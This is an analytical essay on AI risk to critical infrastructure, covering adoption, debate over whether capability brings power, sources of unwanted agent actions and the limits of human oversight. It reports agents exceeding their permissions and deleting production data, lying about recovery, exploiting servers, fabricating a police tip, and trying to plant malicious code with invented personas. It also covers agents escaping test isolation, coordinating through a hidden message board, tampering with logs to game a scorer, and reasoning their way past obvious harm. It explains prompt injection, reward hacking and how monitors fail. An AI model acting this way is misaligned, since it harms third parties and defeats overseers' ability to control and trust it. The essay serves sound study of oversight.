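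The researchers found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology. They found limited use of older kinds of machine learning, for instance to help operators monitor infrastructure. The energy sector was considering using AI to control infrastructure in real time, with people involved in the decisions. The researchers found no current or near-term use of AI in the water sector's operational technology, though their official sources on water were old and short on detail. They could not tell how many of the thousands of organisations in finance, energy and water used AI, or for what.

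Accounts disagree about how far infrastructure operators have adopted advanced AI. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe formal adoption as cautious and tightly controlled. Ewbank writes in HSToday that agents went from pilot projects to operational infrastructure in little over a year, and that AI systems now manage energy distribution and factory processes. She names no utility and gives no adoption figures, and the "AI systems" she says manage energy distribution could include forecasting and optimisation software much older than today's agents.

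The research institute RAND Europe is trying to fill the gap with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The project's description, *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, lists current uses of AI in sectors such as energy and water, including predictive maintenance (predicting which pump will fail next), monitoring, demand forecasting and support for operational decisions. It gives no percentages, and reports that little is known about where organisations use AI or how much they depend on it, and that the evidence is scattered across sectors. The researchers plan to measure how exposed operators are to AI separately from how well prepared they are for its failures, because an operator that uses AI heavily may still be safer than a lighter user if it has good fallbacks and the other has none.

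AI is well established in energy for forecasting and monitoring, and probably in water too, although the share of utilities using it is unknown. There is little evidence that language-model agents directly control pumps or breakers, and the evidence published so far is not enough to show that AI already runs the water supply. Some cases may be hidden because the systems are classified or the companies are cautious, and a survey from 2024 would have missed anything newer.

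### The objection that capability is not power

The best-known objection to this whole line of argument comes from an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that it doesn't come automatically with capability. People who fear superintelligence, they write, expect very capable systems to become powerful whatever anyone does, and so concentrate on making them well-behaved. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but propose to keep capable systems from gaining too much power. They therefore grant that the system can do a great deal, but dispute that people will give it dangerous access.

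Their main evidence is how slowly careful institutions adopt new methods. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that tests don't reveal. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a common treatment for sepsis.

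They conclude from this that, as a general rule, an organisation gives a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. Suppose a robot, told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and would never give it access to a power station.

The evidence on formal adoption supports their view, since utilities with four-year budgets and demanding regulators seem slow to let AI near their controls. Informal adoption is evidence against it. Unapproved chatbots reached 26 of 27 Australian operators without passing any reliability test, and vendors' AI features arrived in the same way. So far this has mostly led to leaked documents, but it shows that AI can also enter without official approval.

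Even where organisations follow the rule, it also offers little protection against rare mistakes, because a trial in a less important setting mostly exposes frequent ones. The thousand pumping stations described earlier, which all stop together about once in 27 years, would pass almost any trial. The essay also excludes military AI, and therefore Clegg's satellites, as a subject needing separate treatment.

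The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative organisations, while the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their hospitals. This argument is only half right for infrastructure. The boldest utility probably determines when the first accident happens, but a failure can hit hundreds of utilities at once only if the cautious ones have adopted AI too. The group concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where factories need new equipment.

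Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that such figures mix very different uses. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but some used it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. This is far below 76%, which suggests that the result depends heavily on what a survey asks. They also note that air traffic control, one of the systems Th1nk gets into, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

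The same guide says that many limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. The words in brackets make this prediction partly advice. If the limits hold only because people maintain them, then organisations have to keep choosing slow adoption.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three contributors to *AI 2027* agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems. They also thought AI might still be unfit in 2029 for settings that demand very high reliability. They expected AI to be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but its mathematical results of 2026 already count against that forecast. These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose case never depended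 on capabilities stalling, but they do mean that institutions have less time to put external limits in place than either side assumed.

They narrowed the claim in later replies. In May 2026, they used their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, to answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but not of the risks. They explained that their argument about slow adoption applied to jobs. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The same presumably holds for an AI system that takes access for itself, because a utility's procurement rules can delay the access it grants but can't stop a system from exploiting a flaw in its firewall.

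In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study these bottlenecks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will limit the pace of change more than capabilities do. They now describe resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from failures, as the most neglected defence and want to make it central. This makes sense if institutions will fail to prevent some dangerous access.

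## Why a capable system does things nobody asked for

An agent with far too much access does no harm if it does only what people want, so the argument also depends on its third premise, that a capable system sometimes acts in ways nobody wanted. An agent can go wrong in four ways: it can make a simple mistake, misread an instruction, pursue something other than what people want, or follow an instruction that an outsider has planted. A utility needs to tell these apart because a fix for one often does nothing for the others.

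### Four sources of unwanted action

In a plain error, the agent has the right task but carries it out incorrectly. Suppose a water company's agent has to close valve 17B for a repair but closes 17D because two drawings label the valves differently. The agent was still trying to close the valve the company wanted closed. A better model would make fewer such errors, and rechecking the drawings would catch some of the rest.

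An AI system may do something nobody asked for because it misunderstands an instruction. For example, a supervisor in a grid control room might ask an agent to "clear the alarms before the morning shift", meaning that it should find out what set each one off. The agent instead marks all two hundred as acknowledged without investigating them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this kind of misunderstanding a common risk, especially where people define a task poorly. It is often easy to fix, because the supervisor can give more detail or the agent can ask what she means.

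The best-known form of misalignment is specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent told to keep a system running might switch off security updates. If each monthly update requires a ten-minute restart, skipping them adds two hours of uptime a year. The agent's score is then perfect, at least until someone breaks in through a hole that an update would have closed. Questioning a system does not always reveal misalignment, since this agent might explain very well why security updates matter even though its goal doesn't count them. Misalignment can also come from training, without any badly worded goal, if training leaves a system with a habit such as finishing tasks almost regardless of the consequences.

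The last source of unrequested actions is an outsider who plants instructions in material the system reads. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the documents it reads as text, so it can treat a sentence in a document as a command from its user. Security specialists call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. For example, a railway's maintenance agent might read a supplier's email containing a hidden instruction to download a program, and follow it. Improving the wording of the railway's own instructions would be a weak defence, because the attacker can also write instructions that the model may follow.

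Incidents often have more than one cause, and a log of an agent's actions may fit two or three of these explanations. A rough test is to repeat the situation with a clearer instruction. If the behaviour disappears, the agent had probably misread the original instruction.

### How training can reward persistence

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, a descendant of Turing's reward signal. The agent attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat the steps in high-scoring attempts.

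Suppose the agent can't finish its task without a password it was never given. It could stop and report the problem, or it could find the password in somebody else's files and carry on. A checker that looks only at the result gives full marks for carrying on and none for stopping, the same score it gives an attempt that produced gibberish.

A penalty for breaking rules helps only if the checker catches enough of the breaches. Let finishing earn 1 point and stopping 0, and suppose that a workaround always finishes the task. If the checker catches workarounds with probability d and deducts P points for each one it catches, a workaround still pays on average when

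(1 − d) − d × P > 0, or P < (1 − d) / d

The penalty has to exceed nine times the reward for success if the checker catches one workaround in ten, and 99 times the reward if it catches one in a hundred.

Developers could instead reward honest stopping, but this could make an agent give up on tasks it might have solved. With no penalty and the same one-in-ten detection rate, an honest stop would have to earn more than 0.9 points to beat the workaround. An agent with an even chance of solving a difficult task would then score better by giving up at once. Developers want some persistence, because customers wouldn't buy an agent that gave up at the first error message. How far an agent should persist depends on what it has permission to do, but a checker that examines only the finished work has no information about those permissions.

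Real training is less crude than this, and developers also train models to respect limits. The evidence that training for success causes the problem is still fairly indirect. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, suggests such training as a cause of misconduct by one of Anthropic's models, but the researchers had no inside information about how the company trained the model.

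Anthropic tested a related idea in a November 2025 paper, described in IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The researchers trained an experimental model on real coding tasks and studied what happened when it learned to cheat on them. The model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. This result makes it harder to dismiss cheating in training as harmless, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers had deliberately taught the model about possible cheats.

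### Replit's deleted database

The deleted database mentioned earlier belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. In July 2025 he was building an application with Replit's AI agent, and he described the experience in public posts. He had announced a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission, but it could still run commands on the live database. During the freeze it deleted the data, including records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

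The agent then wrote that Lemkin could not restore the database. He tried anyway and it worked, so the incident caused only some lost time and a bad fright. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

The agent is unlikely to have misread the code freeze, which is about as clear as instructions get. It explained that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence, since a language model will usually supply a plausible reason when asked for one. It may have made a plain error or had a trained habit of fixing whatever looks broken. Separating the databases would have protected Lemkin in either case. The false statement about recovery is in some ways more worrying than the deletion, because a less stubborn customer might have believed it and given up on his data.

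### Amazon's rebuilt environment and the question of blame

In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, gave the company's coding agent, Kiro, a task that *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes as a routine bug fix. Kiro could change the production environment, the live system that customers use, and it chose to delete that environment and rebuild it. The resulting outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which retells a Financial Times investigation.

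The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon says the outage affected none of its hundreds of other services and prompted no customer enquiries. It blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, in the Financial Times, adds that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

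Employees gave the newspaper a different account. They said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. According to The Decoder, one senior employee said there had been at least two production outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

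Amazon is making a common objection to this argument, that such incidents are human configuration errors and the AI system's involvement is incidental. The objection is partly right. By both accounts, the permissions were too wide, and narrower ones would have limited the system to fixing the bug. Amazon also points out that the same misconfiguration could have caused trouble with any developer tool or a person typing commands.

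A wrong permission explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why deletion looked like a good way to fix a routine bug. A conventional tool would have deleted the environment only if somebody had told it to, and most engineers would have hesitated. Amazon has not published a record of the agent's steps, so outsiders can't tell why it chose deletion. The agent may have applied a habit from test systems, where deleting and rebuilding is often sensible.

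The objection also weakens the argument less than it seems to. The argument doesn't depend on the AI system being solely to blame, and the more often people misconfigure access, the more the system's unwanted acts matter. The objection is most useful for choosing a fix, because Amazon could introduce peer review within weeks, while nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's judgement.

### Forms, fees and a false police tip

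Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less dramatic cases. Its Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. It classed most of the behaviour as "persistence", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

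In the clearest example of persistence in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a model was using a university's public analysis tool to do calculations. When the tool returned an error, the model exploited a flaw in the university's server and finished the calculations there. No attacker was involved, and the task was harmless. A person who got the same error would probably have emailed the university.

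Other cases look like simple mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, was told to fill in a form and stop before submitting it. It submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Training these models to be less persistent would probably not have prevented either mistake.

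On 18 July 2026, Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had access to the live internet, with orders never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

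The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it did not harm the investigation. The Philadelphia police still objected to an AI system posing as a witness and called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic shut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, when it sent the police a tip containing invented evidence. If so, the incident most resembles a misread instruction. Somebody had written a list of forbidden acts that didn't include this one. An office temp would not need such a rule, but it seems that people can't yet rely on an agent to follow unstated rules. A longer list would have stopped this tip, but no list can cover every act that should be forbidden.

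### Nineteen actions in 122 test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often agents misbehaved in a test that went wrong in July 2026. The test was a cyber-security challenge in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope, aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

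Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%, went out of scope. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a rate of several per cent. The 19 actions were also not independent, because most were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online.

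The test conditions were also unusual. UK AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see how much the models could do. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no solution existed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The institute says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

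The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sees these conditions as the main explanation. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, and she thinks talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, replies in effect that agents from several companies have now acted in ways nobody authorised, even though their makers could lose billions as a result. In one of the other incidents that summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

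Mitchell's explanation best fits the runs with the faulty prompt. It fits less well the runs where agents had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended but went outside it anyway. It also doesn't fit the university server case well, because nobody had asked that model to hack anything.

Serious cases appear to be rare in most settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a partner's configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. The company then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe. Most of that work probably offered no way to reach an outside system, so the scan can't show how often serious cases occur when agents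 have that access. A utility's agent would fall somewhere between the tests and most of the scanned work, with real access but no order to break in.

### Will more capable systems understand what people mean?

It is reasonable to expect plain errors and misread instructions to become less common as systems become more capable. A more capable system should be better at working out what people want, and would see that nobody who asks for high uptime wants an unprotected server. The supervisor with two hundred alarms would probably get a better result from a stronger model.

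In a follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues tested what Mythos 5 understood separately from what it did. They reconstructed the point at which it was about to submit its malicious code, using the summary of earlier work that an agent keeps during a long task. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In one set of trials the model continued the task with simulated tools that could harm nobody, and in another the researchers asked it about the situation.

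After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every trial. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 trials, a 12% failure rate that would still be alarming at a chemical plant. The explicit ban therefore worked far better than information from which the model could have inferred it.

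Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question, and only three models showed it clearly when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

Mythos 5 also tended to reason towards conclusions that let it finish the task. It argued, for instance, that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these were ordinary mistakes, some would presumably have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and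 think the motive was probably to complete the task.

Capability alone does not predict this behavior well. In 100 further simulated scenarios, the researchers measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate rose from 8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 60% for the more capable Mythos 5, and from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But it was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the July incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%.

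The low figures are the best evidence for optimism, since they suggest that developers can train away much of this behaviour while models keep improving. But Anthropic's newer models also recognised far more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at spotting the test. GPT-6 Astra's high figure has a different weakness, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning included the statement that its tools were returning fake results.

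The models also held back for different reasons. Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and the two newer OpenAI models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. A more capable model that reasoned the same way would get past more of those obstacles.

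## What oversight requires and where it falls short

An unwanted action does little harm if somebody catches it in time, so the argument's fourth premise is about the people who watch the system. For oversight to work, someone has to see the action, understand what it will do, have the authority and means to stop it, and stop it before the harm occurs.

Suppose an agent at a gas company begins to lower the pressure in a main that supplies a hospital. If the control room's screen shows only the agent's own summary, "network balanced", nobody sees the pressure drop. If the screen does show it, a trainee might notice the drop without knowing that the hospital is on that main. A shift engineer would know, but company rules may let only a manager override the agent, and the manager may be at lunch. If the manager returns and overrides the agent twenty minutes later, the hospital's boilers may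 already be out.

Oversight fails if any of the four conditions fails. If each holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it held, the gas company stops only about 66% of improper actions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To match the water company in the earlier calculation, which missed 10% of improper actions, the gas company would need each condition to hold about 97.4% of the time. Improving the wrong condition also achieves little. If the engineer can reach someone with authority only half the time, the company can't stop more than 50% of improper actions, even with perfect screens.

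### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

People can check an agent's work before it acts, while it acts or afterwards. When a person has to approve each action, the check can't come too late, because nothing happens until she agrees. But she usually sees a single step, such as "close valve 12", and has to work out what the agent is trying to achieve. The agent also spends most of its time waiting for her.

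A supervisor with the power to interrupt lets the agent work and stops it when something looks wrong. He sees the steps in order, so he may notice that the sequence is odd before any single step looks dangerous. But the system doesn't prompt him to check, and by the time he reacts, the agent has often taken the first bad step.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards gives people the most time to understand it. An auditor can read a whole week of actions, compare several agents and ask colleagues about anything strange. This works well for mistakes that people can undo, but a water company can't recall contaminated water that its customers have already drunk. The auditor also depends on a complete and accurate log, so the agent must not be able to edit it.

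A sensible organisation would combine the three forms of checking according to how easily it could reverse an action. It might let an agent draft reports freely, monitor the agent while it schedules repairs, and require approval before it changes a chlorine dose. Each form still needs someone's attention, and an agent can use that up quickly.

### Nine hundred actions an hour

Suppose a company's AI agent acts every 4 seconds, or 900 times an hour. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds to check an action can check 120 an hour, or 13% of them. If the agent has to wait for her approval each time, it slows to 120 actions an hour, and the company loses most of the speed it paid for. To keep the agent at full speed, the company would need eight reviewers working with hardly any breaks.

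The company could instead have her check a random 13% of the actions. She would see a single bad action about one time in eight. If the harm required two actions, such as closing both valves that feed one district, she would see both less than 2% of the time.

It would be better to have software pick out the 120 riskiest actions each hour for the reviewer to check. If the software picks out 95% of the dangerous actions and she recognises 80% of those, the company stops 76% of all dangerous actions. But dangerous actions are presumably rare. If there is one a week, she would approve about 4,800 harmless actions in a 40-hour week for every one she should refuse, and it is doubtful that anyone could keep recognising 80% of the dangerous ones that way.

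Interrupting has a similar limit. Even if a supervisor needs only a minute to notice a problem, understand it and press stop, the agent takes 15 more actions in that time.

### Why people are poor monitors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of these difficulties in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Research on attention had already shown that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a screen where very little happens. An automatic alarm can help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

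Taking over from the automation is also hard. Operators who seldom control the plant by hand get worse at it, yet the automation hands them control when conditions are unusual and the job takes more skill than normal. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. She added that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

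She also saw that checking a computer's decisions can be impossible in principle. If a company uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, then a person can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look roughly acceptable. The problem is worse with an agent that outperforms its supervisor at the task.

Later researchers used the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with students in a simulated flight task. Some students had a very reliable but imperfect computer that warned them of events they needed to respond to. They missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without the computer, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed 3%.

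Expertise gives only limited protection against wrong automated advice. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The two studies suggest that human checks are weakest when the automated aid is wrong, which is rare but is the reason for having the checks. They don't show that people do better overall without automated help, since a good aid is right most of the time.

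### What users do with approval prompts

Coding agents provide the best recent data on how people supervise AI, because millions of programmers use them and the software records every click. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since approving 97% could be right if 97% of the proposed commands are harmless.

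Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, a separate program that examines each action before the agent takes it, blocked 89% of the same commands.

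Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was announcing that this automatic check would replace manual approval as the default for many customers. The testers were working in a practice environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that constant prompts tire people out but notes that the automatic check still let through 11% of the commands.

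Human testers caught few of the commands that the automatic check missed. The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of the remaining 116, about 5%, so using both checks together would have blocked 943. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16. The commands that got past the software apparently also looked harmless to people.

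People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to review. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic introduced plan approval partly because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Many of the rejections are probably about the quality of the work rather than safety, but they still show that those users read the plans.

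Users also switch the prompts off. Among Claude Code users, 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Setting permissions in advance is also difficult. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants trained an imaginary personal assistant to share their data and often granted it too much or too little access.

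Experienced users appear to approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt the agent more often. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) summarises an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users let the agent do everything without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users may well be supervising better, since they save their attention for moments that look wrong. But people also interrupt an agent to add a detail or change their minds, so the figures don't show how many dangerous actions they stopped.

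All these figures come from programming, where people can undo most mistakes. A control room operator has more training, and a well-designed system would ask her for fewer approvals, so her refusal rate could be much better than 13.6%. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session is harder to dismiss, because it matches what Bainbridge wrote about attention long before coding agents existed.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

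The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how all four conditions can fail at an organisation with plenty of expertise. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. To see the models' full ability, it had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of it.

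According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. It called the test environment "highly isolated", though the agents could reach an internal service that supplied approved software. They got around these restrictions by exploiting weaknesses in the systems around the test.

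The first known sign came on 13 May, when agents took over two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers. OpenAI missed this probing at the time. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, uncovered it months later, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports. There is no evidence that it led to a breach.

OpenAI's staff did see the next signs. On 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission, but nobody stopped the tests. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

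In early July, the agents overloaded the service hosting their message board and caused an outage. The investigation showed that they had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI cleared the board, repaired the flaw and, believing the problem was fixed, resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had rebuilt the board by another method (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026).

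The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, joining gradually as others posted what they had found. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that agents did much of the work within 13 hours, so a supervisor who was away overnight could have missed much of it.

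Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system was responsible. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal tool flagged unusual activity, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents. It told the public on 21 July.

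Stopping the agents took even longer. OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July and halted training two days later, but on 29 July it found one last version still running. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) count 64 days from the internal team's first observation to that discovery.

The damage was limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and some credentials and internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or software. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and such a tool is much less useful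 if the system it watches can obtain its credentials.

### Why so many people missed it

Part of the problem was that OpenAI was not watching its evaluations closely. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee says the company carefully monitors agents on its internal coding platform but runs models under evaluation on a separate system that it doesn't monitor by default. Several evaluations often run at once and produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up, according to sources in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

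OpenAI also said around the time of the disclosure that it had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions; previously, it had judged each step separately. Stephen Casper of Harvard said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that this should be standard. A reviewer could easily dismiss a single message on an internal board as clutter, but would find it much harder to dismiss a thousand of them read in order.

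The staff who handled the June alert saw the message board and knew agents were using it. They seem not to have understood where it could lead, and perhaps lacked a rule telling them to stop first and investigate afterwards. Authority was a problem higher up in the company. Months before the intrusion, two employees emailed executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously but recognises that it needs to move faster on security.

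The agents put more effort into deceiving the test's automatic scorer than into hiding from people. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that OpenAI invited to investigate, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that it would accept their answers as honest work. The agents tampered with records of their own actions for the same reason. Early accounts said they broke in to steal the test answers, but the investigators found that they could already produce an answer to any of the problems. OpenAI's staff missed this large operation even though the agents made only a modest attempt to avoid them, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to catch a more careful one.

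The review afterwards suffered from the same shortage of attention. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning. At 30 seconds each, the messages alone would take one person about 73 eight-hour days to read. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the attack. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said the investigators don't believe that agent deceived them but can't confirm this. Their review also dealt mostly with the week of 7 to 13 July, so it provides little information about the warnings in May and June.

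### A warning or ordinary negligence

OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about highly capable agents, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that the incident showed the highest level of autonomy seen in a language model's hacking. Cotra calls relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes in them if they still have the same motives.

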